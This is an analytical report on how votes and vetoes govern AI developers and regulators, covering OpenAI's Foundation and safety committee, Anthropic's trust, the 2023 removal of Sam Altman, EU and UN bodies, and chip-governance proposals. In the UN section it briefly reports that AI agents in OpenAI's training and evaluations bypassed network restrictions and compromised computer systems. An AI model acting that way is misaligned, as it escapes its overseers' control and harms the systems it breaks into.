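In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh the public interest as well as profit. Stokel-Walker reports that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the corporation. OpenAI confirmed the Foundation's control over its board in an agreement with California's attorney general.

The OpenAI Foundation has a stronger power of appointment than Anthropic's trustees. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, five of nine directors, for example, could replace the company's entire board with people who agree with them. Three of Anthropic's trustees could choose four of the company's seven directors, but the other three would stay.

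However, many people sit on both the Foundation's board and the company's. Suppose the Foundation has nine directors and seven of them also sit on the company's board. A majority needs five votes, and at least three would have to come from those seven, so the Foundation could not remove the company's board without votes from some of that board's own members. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks such directors will find it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." She still prefers the agreement to earlier proposals that would have left the non-profit mainly to give out grants.

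Two members of the Foundation's board have no vote on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as an observer. Christiano was also one of the first five trustees at Anthropic, which suggests that the pool of candidates for such posts may be small.

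### When the safety committee can stop a release

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the chief executive makes the first decision on a release. The agreement with California then lets the Safety and Security Committee halt the release or require changes to safety procedures. The committee's power to overrule the company's own safety standards is unusually strong on paper, but if it splits evenly on a halt, a release that the chief executive has approved goes ahead.

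Conflicts of interest can make a halt even harder. The table shows how many votes committees of different sizes would need for a halt if one member stepped aside.

| Members of the committee | Votes needed if all take part | If one steps aside and the base is all members | If one steps aside and the base is members able to vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
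| 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The choice of base matters only on the committee of four, where it determines whether any one of the other three members could block a halt. The people best qualified to judge a frontier model have often worked for its developer or a rival, so conflicts of interest could regularly keep members of a safety committee from voting. Naming substitutes for those members would prevent their absence from favouring release.

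The committee can stop a dangerous model directly, within the limits of its authority. The Foundation's full board can replace OpenAI's directors, who can then replace the chief executive, but this takes longer and affects the whole company. A committee that only wanted to delay one release would have little reason to ask the board to start a fight over who runs OpenAI.

### Founder control at other companies

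Some of their competitors give control to fewer people. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, concentrated power in Elon Musk's hands when it went public in 2026, according to the Straits Times. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin own most of the ten-vote shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, but neither alone has a majority of Alphabet's votes.

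Ten-vote shares let a founder keep control with a small part of a company. If a founder owns a share x of the company, all of it in ten-vote shares, and everyone else has one vote per share, the founder's part of the votes is

10x / (1 + 9x).

A founder has more than half the votes when x is more than 1/11, or about 9.1%. A founder with 5% would have 34% of the votes, and one with 20% would have 71%. A founder who sells enough shares loses this control, and giving ten-vote shares to other people raises the stake a founder needs. The 50.1% at Anthropic stays the same however small the founders' stakes become, as long as enough founders remain in Founder LLC.

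Anthropic's system at least requires four of seven people to agree, which protects against one person's errors. But the seven built the company together, and some have known one another for more than a decade, so they are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

Anthropic's trust can choose most of the directors against the founders' wishes, assuming HeadTopics is wrong about the seventh seat. No other developer discussed here has a body quite like it. At a company where one person holds a majority of the votes for every seat, a director who opposes a release needs that person's support to stay on the board. Anthropic's trust could protect such a director from the founders, as OpenAI's Foundation could from investors.

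### Insulation and its price

Anthropic's main argument for the trust is that AI could harm people who have no contract with the company. Customers and workers can negotiate with Anthropic, but the public can't charge it for the risk of a disaster. In an ordinary corporation, only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, so directors have strong reasons to put profit first. Anthropic argued in 2023 that a majority of directors should also answer to people with no financial stake in the company.

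Control by founders or trustees can also stop a buyer from changing the mission. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its structure could make it harder to force a merger or remove directors. According to HeadTopics, the law professor Stavros Gadinis drew a comparison with Musk's purchase of Twitter. Twitter's directors had to choose between selling at a high price, as their duty to shareholders required, and resisting him. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also have considered the effects on people other than shareholders.

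Anthropic's record gives this argument some support. The company limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities, and has chosen not to build image and video generators. But Anthropic says that not building the generators also saved computing power for its other priorities, and neither decision shows the trust overruling the founders. The decisions are better evidence that the founders will sometimes give up revenue than that the trustees could make them do so.

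Insulation from outside investors also protects a controlling founder's bad decisions. Investors cannot remove a founder who ignores a danger any more easily than one who ignores demands for a quick profit. Meta, for example, resisted for years shareholder activists who raised concerns about children's safety. In August 2026, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle such concerns, the Straits Times reports.

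That makes the choice of people especially important. Kevin Frazier, the law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, calls Anthropic's trust "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He thinks the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission, but it also raises doubts about the trustees' independence. Trustees who share the founders' aims are more likely to resist investors, but they are also more likely to miss the founders' mistakes.

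The people who hold these votes will eventually be replaced. Fried, a critic of giving separate bodies the job of guarding a company's mission, told Fortune (2026) that a company must "imagine successors who are not as congenial." He points to the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where such an arrangement broke down. His warning applies especially to bodies that choose their own members, because one poor set of appointments can affect the next.

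Outsiders don't know whether two, three or five trustees can change the board. Anthropic could answer some of the criticism by publishing the trustees' voting rule and the terms for changing the trust. Loops argues that the public has an interest in knowing who controls increasingly capable models. Secrecy might protect the trust a little from someone who wanted to exploit a weakness, but the company and its major investors are best placed to do that and may already know the terms.

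OpenAI's arrangement rests on an agreement with a public official, which gives it outside protection that a private trust lacks. Fried thinks the company's removal of "safely" from its mission statement matters little as long as the Foundation keeps its veto over safety. He worries more about what will happen to the structure as OpenAI prepares to sell shares to the public. Investors who bought shares would have a strong reason to press for weaker controls, and the Foundation, which owns a quarter of the company, would also gain from a higher share price.

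## The vote that removed OpenAI's chief executive in 2023

Four directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. They were a majority only because other directors had left the board. OpenAI (2023) described the board, which belonged to a non-profit, as the governing body for all of the company's activities. Its six directors were Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three people from outside the company. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, a policy researcher. Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to remove Altman.

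### How four votes became enough

At the start of 2023 the board had nine directors. The venture capitalist Reid Hoffman, the former congressman Will Hurd and the technology executive Shivon Zilis all left before November. A court document published by Law360 dates Zilis's resignation to March 2023. The table shows the result at each board size if the four had voted together and everyone else had opposed them.

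| Directors in office | Votes needed | The four's share of the board | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 44% | Fails, 4 to 5 |
| 8 | 5 | 50% | Fails, 4 to 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 57% | Passes, 4 to 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 67% | Passes, 4 to 2 |

The four recruited no one, but three departures turned them from a minority of the board into a two-thirds majority. Any two of those departures would have given them a majority. The third widened their margin, but they still needed all four votes, because a majority of six is four.

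With nine directors, the four would have needed Hoffman, Hurd or Zilis to join them. If each had an independent 50% chance of agreeing, the chance of at least one agreeing would have been 87.5%. At 10% each, it would have been 27%. The true odds are unknown, though Zilis later testified that she had raised concerns about Altman on a couple of occasions. But each approach to another director would have risked a leak.

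In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. He had been waiting for a board majority that was not obviously friendly with Altman, and the departures from the board created one.

### What the bylaws required

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the non-profit filed with California's attorney general, contains its bylaws of January 2016. The directors were also the corporation's "members", and only the members could elect or remove a director. A majority of all members (four, if there were six) could remove a director by signing a written consent, without giving a reason, holding a meeting or notifying the other members.

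The board had to follow stricter procedures to dismiss a chief executive. It could act at a meeting, normally with at least 48 hours' notice to every director, or without one if every director consented in writing. Altman was a director, so he would have had either two days' warning or a veto. Two days might have been enough for him and Brockman to win over one of the other four directors, and the resulting 3 to 3 tie would have left him in his job.

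The four could avoid both problems by voting in two stages. Acting as members, they could first use their four votes out of six to remove Altman and Brockman from the board by written consent. The four would then be the only directors, so their signatures would count as the unanimous consent needed to dismiss the chief executive.

The known events fit this route. The four signed a document on 16 November, the day before the announcement, and Altman and Brockman lost their seats. The exact rules in force are less certain. The 2016 bylaws allowed at most seven directors, but the board later had nine, so OpenAI must have changed or departed from that limit. It may have changed other provisions too.

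Altman learned of the decision on a video call at about noon Pacific time on 17 November, five to ten minutes before it took effect. Sutskever told Brockman within the next half hour, and the public announcement followed about thirty minutes later. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had little notice. The board named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive.

### How the four reached agreement

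Much of what is known about the weeks before the vote comes from OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to Fortune (2026), Toner testified by video that one starting point was when Sutskever approached her and confided his concerns about Altman. She said the directors spoke of "a pattern of behavior" and had no single cause for their decision.

One or more of the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, then asked Sutskever for supporting evidence. He wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He sent it only to the three outside directors, in a disappearing email, and wrote a similar memo about Brockman. Sutskever said he had kept the memo from Altman because Altman would have found a way to make the discussions disappear. The four had good reason for secrecy because they needed all four of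 their votes to remove Altman.

Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever named several other people who could confirm or deny the accusations, but he didn't speak to them and didn't recall discussing that option with the other directors. He said in his deposition that he had believed Murati fully and had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. He also said the process was rushed, which he blamed on the board's inexperience.

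An error in Murati's evidence could therefore have misled all four directors, although the outsiders also had some reasons of their own. Toner testified that they had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026).

The alliance was also new. In October 2023, Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, a competitor. He thought publishing it was close to inappropriate for a director. He discussed with Altman whether to ask her to leave the board, and at one point he supported doing so.

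Toner's departure alone would not have protected Altman from removal. Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley could still have removed him by 3 to 2 on a five-member board. Altman would have needed an ally in Toner's seat to get a tie. But if Sutskever had stayed on Altman's side, the three outsiders could not have acted, with or without vacancies.

### Where the agreement broke

The four disagreed almost immediately after the vote. Over the weekend, they spoke with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever recalled that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other three were much more supportive. The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles.

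On Sunday 19 November, the board chose Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming company Twitch, to replace Murati instead of bringing Altman back. By the next day, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees, or 97%, had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed, and he publicly apologised for his part in removing Altman.

Sutskever later told the court he had feared the company would be destroyed if he didn't change sides, and he called his reversal a "Hail Mary", according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). He had avoided the internet for most of the weekend. In his deposition, he said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

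With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four directors, and three votes made a majority. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could have kept Altman out even after Sutskever changed his mind. The cohesion formula covers only the vote itself, but this faction had to stay united afterwards, under much greater pressure. Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year* reports that Sutskever voted to reinstate Altman, but at least two of the other three directors also had to change their position.

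### How people without votes reversed the decision

Employees could not vote on who led OpenAI, but they could leave. On 20 November, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new research team, and it proposed to take in other OpenAI employees through a new subsidiary. The offer let employees threaten to leave without giving up their work together, because they could continue the same research under Altman at a company that the four directors did not control.

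Some of the employees who signed may not have been willing to leave, and the directors never found out how many would have. Signing carries little risk once most colleagues have signed, and Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman. Employees also had money at stake, because Altman's removal endangered a planned share sale that valued the company at $86 billion. Several investors were also pressing for his return.

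The board also lost the support of the people it chose to run the company. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but she wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports her testimony that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Shear threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

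Sutskever described a meeting in which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. She had a point in principle, because the non-profit existed to make AI benefit humanity and the company was only a means to that end. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree. But Microsoft's offer weakened her argument, since OpenAI's collapse would probably have moved the research elsewhere rather than stopped it.

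Nobody could legally force the remaining directors to give in. Under the 2016 bylaws, only they could elect new directors, so they had to approve their own replacements, which gave them some bargaining power. Altman had insisted that everyone who voted to remove him should resign, but D'Angelo stayed. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back at first, and Altman agreed to an investigation. The new board consisted of D'Angelo, the economist Larry Summers and the technology executive Bret Taylor, who became chair. Taylor (2023) said its priorities were to stabilise the company, recruit a qualified and diverse board and improve its governance. The two newcomers could outvote D'Angelo, so the directors who had removed Altman no longer controlled the board.

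Musk's complaint, published by HackerNoon, alleges that Microsoft and Altman seized the board by forcing out most of the directors and replacing them with compliant allies whom Altman had picked. The directors did face pressure to leave, but the rest of the claim fits poorly with the settlement, which kept one of Altman's opponents on the board and kept Altman off it until March 2024.

OpenAI has since changed the rule for dismissing its chief executive. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports an analysis by David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk, which found that dismissal now requires two thirds of the company's non-employee directors instead of a simple majority of the non-profit's board. Whether this makes Altman harder to fire, as Shopifreaks suggests, depends on the size of the board and how many directors are employees. In 2023 only three of the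 six directors were non-employees, so the new rule would have required two votes instead of four, and they would not have needed Sutskever's. On a board of eight non-employee directors and the chief executive, it requires six votes instead of five.

### Why the directors acted

The board announced that a review had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications" with the directors, and that this hindered their work (DW's *Sam Altman* (2023) quotes the full sentence). This is a serious charge because part-time directors depend on the chief executive for most of what they know about the company, but the statement gave no examples. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had never received a clear explanation.

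The former directors later gave examples. In 2024, Toner said that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. At the trial, Zilis supported part of Toner's account, saying the board had voiced "extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with the directors. She is not a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer put the accusations of dishonesty to Altman, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was unaware of the accusations.

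The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust and concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI never released a written report, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. If the rules still allowed the members to remove a director without giving a reason, the four could also remove Altman whether or not his conduct mandated it.

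These explanations are compatible. If Altman withheld what the former directors say he did, that would explain why they stopped trusting him. The explanations make it unlikely that a research breakthrough called Q* prompted the vote, as some speculated in the week of the removal. Whether the directors were right to act is harder to judge. The judge said the trial came down to "who the jurors are going to believe" (Mint's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial*), but in May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, which did not settle who had told the truth about 2023. Sutskever's criticism of Altman deserves some extra weight because he owned about $7 billion of OpenAI when he testified, so it could have cost him money.

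### Dismissing a person and holding back a model

OpenAI's directors had the votes to dismiss Altman, but to make the dismissal last, they also needed a willing successor, employees who would stay and investors who would wait. The case proves that a legal majority may be unable to carry out its decision, although it can't show how often this happens.

A committee that holds back a model could be in a stronger position than OpenAI's board was, because refraining from a release asks less of employees than working for a new leader. Unlike the dismissed chief executive, a model cannot negotiate its return or take a job at Microsoft, and a delay can end once the developers fix the problem. The committee could also show employees its safety test results, whereas the directors in 2023 were defending a judgment about one man's honesty that rested partly on confidential complaints. But a long delay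 could cost employees and investors a great deal of money, and researchers who disagreed with it could take their knowledge to a competitor. The events of 2023 don't test any of this, because the directors were not voting on a model.

The release of ChatGPT a year earlier is closer to the kind of decision such a committee makes, but the directors never voted on it. By Toner's account, they learned of the launch only after it had happened, so no voting threshold would have let them stop it. A duty to notify them before each release would have given them more control over the launch than a different threshold.

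## Voting rules in regulators and international bodies

Public bodies usually publish their voting rules, so outsiders can work out who can block a decision and what happens next. The table compares five existing bodies with one proposal.

| Body | Who votes | Needed to pass | Smallest group that can block | If the vote fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of the European Union, on laws | 27 states | 15 states with 65% of the population | 4 states with over 35% of the population | The existing law stays |
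| EU committee on AI Act measures | 27 states | The same | The same 4 states can withhold approval | The European Commission can often act anyway |
| EU scientific panel, on alerts | 60 experts | 31 votes | 30 experts | No alert |
| UN Security Council | 15 states | 9 votes and no veto | 1 permanent member | No action |
| ISO and IEC, on draft standards | National standards bodies | Two thirds of participating members' votes, with no more than a quarter of all votes against | Just over a quarter of votes cast | No standard yet |
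| Proposed rules for AI chips | "Approver" states | Every approver | 1 approver | Old rules continue, or the chips lock |

### Four states, or thirteen

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI. Changing it requires the European Parliament's agreement and a vote in the Council, where a minister represents each member state. The Council approved the latest changes, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), on 29 June 2026.

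According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, a proposal from the European Commission, the Union's executive, passes if at least 15 of the 27 states vote for it and those states have at least 65% of the Union's population. An abstention counts as a vote against. If fewer than four states oppose the proposal, it passes whatever their population.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) sets the population figures for 2026. The Union has 452,162,974 people, so the states supporting a proposal must represent at least 293,905,933 of them. The table shows the outcome if the named states oppose a proposal and all the others support it.

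| States against | Share of population | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, France and Italy | 46.8% | Passes, because only three states oppose it |
| Germany, France, Italy and Malta | 47.0% | Fails |
| Germany, France, Ireland and Luxembourg | 35.0% | Fails by about 1,600 people |
| Germany, France, Ireland and Malta | 35.0% | Passes by about 104,000 people |
| The 13 smallest states | 9.6% | Fails, because only 14 states support it |

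Under the four-state rule, the three largest countries cannot block a law by themselves, so the other 24 states can pass it with 53% of the population. Because a law also needs the support of 15 states, 13 small countries can block one backed by the other 14, which have over 90% of the population.

*Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2012) argues that this double majority gives extra power to the largest and smallest states at the expense of medium-sized ones. It favours weights proportional to the square root of each population, following Penrose, and a threshold of about 61.5% for 27 states. *Voting power and Qualified Majority Voting with a "no vote" option* (Kurth, 2008) shows that the same weights follow if citizens can abstain. With these weights and 2026 populations, Germany would have 10% of the votes, although it has 18.5% of the people.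 A blocking minority would need at least five states, because the four largest would together have only 35% of the votes.

### When the committee gives no opinion

Member states send representatives to both the AI Board and a separate committee, but only the committee votes on the Commission's measures. The Board gives advice, and the Digital Omnibus says it should adopt recommendations on teaching people about AI. Under the AI Act, the Board's members adopt their rules of procedure by a two-thirds majority, so ten states can block a change to those rules.

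The committee votes on implementing acts, the detailed rules that the Commission writes to apply a law. Article 98 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 98 Committee Procedure*, sets up the committee and refers to the procedure in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011). Under that procedure, the committee approves or rejects a draft by the Council's qualified majority rule. If there is no qualified majority either way, the committee gives no opinion.

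The table assumes that no special exception applies and that states vote the same way in an appeal committee, which also represents all 27.

| Votes on a draft | Committee's opinion | What the Commission can do | After an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 15 states for, with 65% of the population | Positive | Must adopt it | – |
| 14 for, 13 against | None | May adopt it | – |
| 13 for, 14 against | None | May not adopt it, but may amend it or appeal | May adopt it |
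| At least 15 states against, with 65% of the population | Negative | May not adopt it, but may amend it or appeal | May not adopt it |

Under the rule in the third row, the Commission can adopt a measure that most states oppose. Opponents need a qualified majority to block it permanently. Any four states with more than 35% of the population can deny them that majority by supporting the draft or abstaining. The same four states could therefore block a law in the Council and prevent a Commission measure from being blocked in the appeal committee.

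Two exceptions prevent the Commission from adopting a draft when the first committee gives no opinion. The first applies if the underlying law forbids adoption without an opinion. *Chapter X Final provisions*, part of another EU law, contains such a ban, but Article 98 of the AI Act does not. The second applies if the draft concerns certain subjects, including the protection of human health or safety. A measure on AI in medical devices could easily qualify, while rules on experts' terms of office probably would not. In either case, the Commission can refer the draft to the appeal committee and adopt it if that committee also gives no opinion.

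Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, reports that the appeal committee considered 12 drafts on health and consumer policy in 2018. The committee gave no opinion on any of them, and the Commission adopted 11. These were disputed cases, so they don't show how often ordinary committees disagree, but they do show how much the default can matter when a committee is divided.

The European Commission does not always want the freedom to decide when a committee gives no opinion. In a proposal to change the procedure, announced in its 2017 work programme, it complained that states sometimes prevented a qualified majority by abstaining or missing the meeting. It wanted them to take more responsibility for the result. Suppose 14 states vote for a draft, three vote against and ten abstain. The committee gives no opinion, because 14 is one short of the required 15, and the Commission takes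 the blame for whatever it decides. If abstentions didn't count, the draft would have 82% support.

When the committee votes in writing, a state that neither objects nor explicitly abstains before the deadline counts as agreeing. Any single state can normally end the written vote and force a meeting, where silence works against the draft. The Commission's representative, who chairs the committee, has no vote but sets the deadline and can amend the draft before states vote.

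The Commission faces political limits on how it uses its discretion. The regulation says that in sensitive areas such as consumer health, the Commission will avoid, "as far as possible", going against a "predominant position" in the appeal committee. This gives a large majority some influence even if it represents less than 65% of the population.

### Sixty experts and an alert

The AI Act also has a scientific panel that can warn the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 members in June. Their powers come from the Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which states that its rules are in line with the opinion of the AI committee.

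| Action | Members needed, of 60 | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a public hearing | 3 | The chair may ask the secretariat to organise one |
| Ask for information from a developer | 20, and the member leading the task | The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate |
| Issue an alert about a model | 31 | The AI Office decides whether to act |

The low threshold for requesting information makes sense because members may need a developer's records to persuade their colleagues that a model is dangerous. Twenty experts can start an inquiry that the other 40 consider unnecessary, although the AI Office can refuse to pursue it.

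An alert needs a majority of all members, so absences count against it. Suppose each expert who votes supports an alert with probability 0.6, independently of the others. If all 60 vote, the alert passes about 93% of the time. If only 48 vote, it passes about 31% of the time, because it still needs 31 votes and 18 of the 48 can block it. Experts who have read the same evidence won't vote independently, but poor attendance would still make an alert harder to issue.

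The panel's internal rules must also cover voting by silence. If silence counted as agreement, inactive members would help pass an alert instead of blocking it. The panel adopts these rules by a simple majority of its members, but its secretariat must first propose them and must agree to them. The AI Office provides the secretariat jointly with the Commission's research service, so the office that receives the alerts has a say in how the panel votes on them.

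Membership rules make it hard for one country or company to capture the panel. No EU country can have more than three members, at least four fifths must come from the EU or associated European countries, and nobody may work for a company that provides AI models. But the Commission appoints members for renewable two-year terms and decides whether to renew them, which could make some members reluctant to embarrass it.

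The panel cannot take a model off the market, even by a unanimous vote. After an alert, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or take stronger measures. If it decides against all of these, it closes the alert. The Office must inform the AI Board before it acts, but does not need the Board's approval. The model therefore stays available after an alert until the Commission decides otherwise.

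### The Security Council and the UN's AI experts

Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block a substantive decision by voting against it, even if the other 14 members agree. In practice, a permanent member that abstains does not block the decision. A substantive decision also needs nine of the 15 votes, so any seven members can block one by withholding their support. Procedural decisions need nine votes from any members.

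By Coleman's measure, ignoring abstentions, the veto reduces the Security Council's power to act from 30% to 2.6%. The 15 members can vote yes or no in 32,768 ways. Of these, 9,949 include at least nine yes votes, and only 848 of those include all five permanent members. Real members often agree, so the Council acts far more often than 2.6% of the time, but a permanent member can always block a decision that would restrict its own AI industry.

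The General Assembly, where each UN member has one vote and none has a veto, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's 40 experts publish findings but cannot require a state or company to follow them. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the panel's first brief, published on 21 September 2026, examined how AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations had bypassed network restrictions and compromised computer systems. The panel concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems.

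A veto over a finding works differently from a veto over an order. If all 40 experts must agree, the least worried can insist on a weaker warning. If a simple majority is enough, it takes 20 to block a finding, but governments may find it easier to dismiss one that nearly half the experts rejected. The panel could warn early without hiding disagreement by publishing the majority's conclusion alongside signed dissents. That option is less useful to the Security Council, which must decide whether to act.

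### Who could change the rules on AI chips

Some proposed agreements would give states much more direct control over AI. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider AI chips with a built-in security processor that enforces internationally agreed rules. For example, the processor could stop a chip from joining a large training run without the required safety tests.

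In one basic design, a small set of major states or groups of states would each hold a digital key, and chips would accept new rules only if every one of these approvers had signed them. This protects each approver from rules aimed at it, but the rules can be no stricter than the most risk-tolerant approver will accept. Adding approvers also makes agreement harder. If each one independently has an 80% chance of accepting a proposed rule, the chance that all of them accept it is 51% with three approvers, 33% with five and 11% with ten.

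The main alternative is to require *k* out of *n* votes and give some states more votes than others. Major companies might also be powerful enough to negotiate votes for themselves. A state could divide its votes among independent representatives, but Aarne and Petrie expect the state would make those representatives vote as a bloc.

A state can block new rules alone if it has at least *n* − *k* + 1 votes, where *n* is the total number of votes and *k* is the number needed to pass a rule. Aarne and Petrie give the threshold as *n* − *k*, which is one vote too few. If a rule needs 67 of 100 votes, a state with 33 cannot block it, because the others still have 67, but a state with 34 can. If three states hold 34, 33 and 33 votes, the first has a veto and is therefore an approver in practice. Neither of the others has one, since the first can pass a rule with either of them.

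#### When the old rules expire

If chip owners could refuse every update, they could keep using old software after the approvers had agreed on stricter rules. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose giving each update an expiry date, perhaps three months away. A chip without a valid update would lock. A disagreement over new rules could then shut down chips around the world, including those of states that had followed the rules.

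One proposal is to let fewer approvers than new rules require extend the existing rules while negotiations continue. The table shows how the number needed for an extension changes each side's power when there are five approvers and new rules need all five.

| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Fewest who can keep the old rules in force | Fewest who can make the chips lock |
|---|---|---|
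| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

With a threshold of one signature, no approver can extract concessions from the others by refusing to sign. But an approver could agree to a stricter rule and then secretly sign an extension of the old one for its own data centres. Requiring three signatures makes such cheating harder, because two other approvers would have to help. But it also lets any three approvers demand concessions in return for keeping the system running. Aarne and Petrie also suggest technical safeguards, such as keeping each approver's key inside a security processor that would not sign two conflicting updates.

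Expired chips could also return to a baseline set of rules instead of locking completely. They could still run small jobs or models that had passed safety checks, but not large research projects. A failed negotiation would then be less likely to harm hospitals and other users. States without a veto might accept a *k* of *n* system more readily, although a major power would probably still object to losing frontier research indefinitely. Aarne and Petrie think this fallback would be very difficult to build into early versions.

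The agreement could also permit only updates that loosen the initial rules. Owners could ignore any update, because their chips would keep working without it, and a blocking minority could always keep the stricter rules in place. This might suit a world that had just paused frontier research after a serious accident and wanted to restart it cautiously. It would be a poor choice if the initial rules failed to cover a danger, since even unanimous approvers could not impose a new restriction on existing chips.

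### What Intelsat did with weighted votes

In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, published by the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Hadshar (2025) propose a different precedent. Intelsat was an international organisation that built and owned a global network of communications satellites. The United States led it, while other countries contributed money and received a share of the control. MacAskill and Hadshar compare communications satellites with AI because both have large commercial uses as well as strategic value.

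Under Intelsat's 1964 interim agreement, members voted in proportion to their financial shares. The United States began with 61%, enough to win any ordinary vote. But on major questions, supporters needed a vote share at least 12.5 percentage points above the largest member's. As new countries joined, the existing members' shares could fall by up to 17%.

| | At the start | After the largest permitted reduction |
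|---|---|---|
| United States | 61% | 50.6% |
| Votes needed for a major decision | 73.5% | 63.1% |
| Votes other members needed to block the United States | Over 26.5% | Over 36.9% |
| Western European members together | 30.5% | About 25.3% |

At first, the Western Europeans could block a major American proposal if they stayed united. After the largest reduction in vote shares, they would have needed help from countries with more than 11% of the votes. New members weakened the Europeans' blocking power even though the American share also fell, because the United States still needed only 12.5% of the votes from other members. Throughout this period, the United States could block any decision by itself.

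The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, ended that individual veto. It tied shares to how much each member used the satellites and prevented any governor on Intelsat's board from casting more than 40% of the votes. A major decision could pass in either of two ways:

- At least four governors with two thirds of the votes supported it.
- All but three of the governors supported it, however few votes they had.

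A governor with 40% of the vote could stop a proposal from reaching two thirds, but the other governors could still pass it by the second route. It took at least four opposing governors to be sure of blocking a proposal, as in the Council of the European Union. The rule protected large investors from a narrow majority without letting any one of them overrule everyone else.

An AI project that copied the 1964 rule would give its leading state control over ordinary decisions and a veto over major ones. Copying the 1973 rule would require that state to trust its partners more. The leading state could also ask to start with the first rule and move to the second as others contributed more. But satellites were useful to each member only as part of a network, while a state that leads in AI may believe it can do well without partners, so it would have more bargaining power than Intelsat's history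 suggests.

### Ballots on AI standards

Technical standards can affect AI companies even when no regulator votes on a particular model. A joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes international AI standards. National standards bodies vote on the drafts, and those active in the committee are called participating members.

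Under the ISO/IEC Directives, a draft international standard is approved if at least two thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes submitted without technical reasons.

Suppose 30 participating members are the only voters.

| For | Against | Abstaining | Votes against, as a share of votes cast | Result |
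|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 7 | 0 | 23% | Passes |
| 22 | 8 | 0 | 27% | Fails |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | 25% | Passes |
| 15 | 6 | 9 | 29% | Fails |

The second test is harder to meet, so the stated two-thirds threshold is in effect three quarters. A draft can pass with only half the participating members in favour if enough of the others abstain. Abstentions count as votes against in the EU Council but not on a standards ballot, where an opponent has to vote no and explain why.

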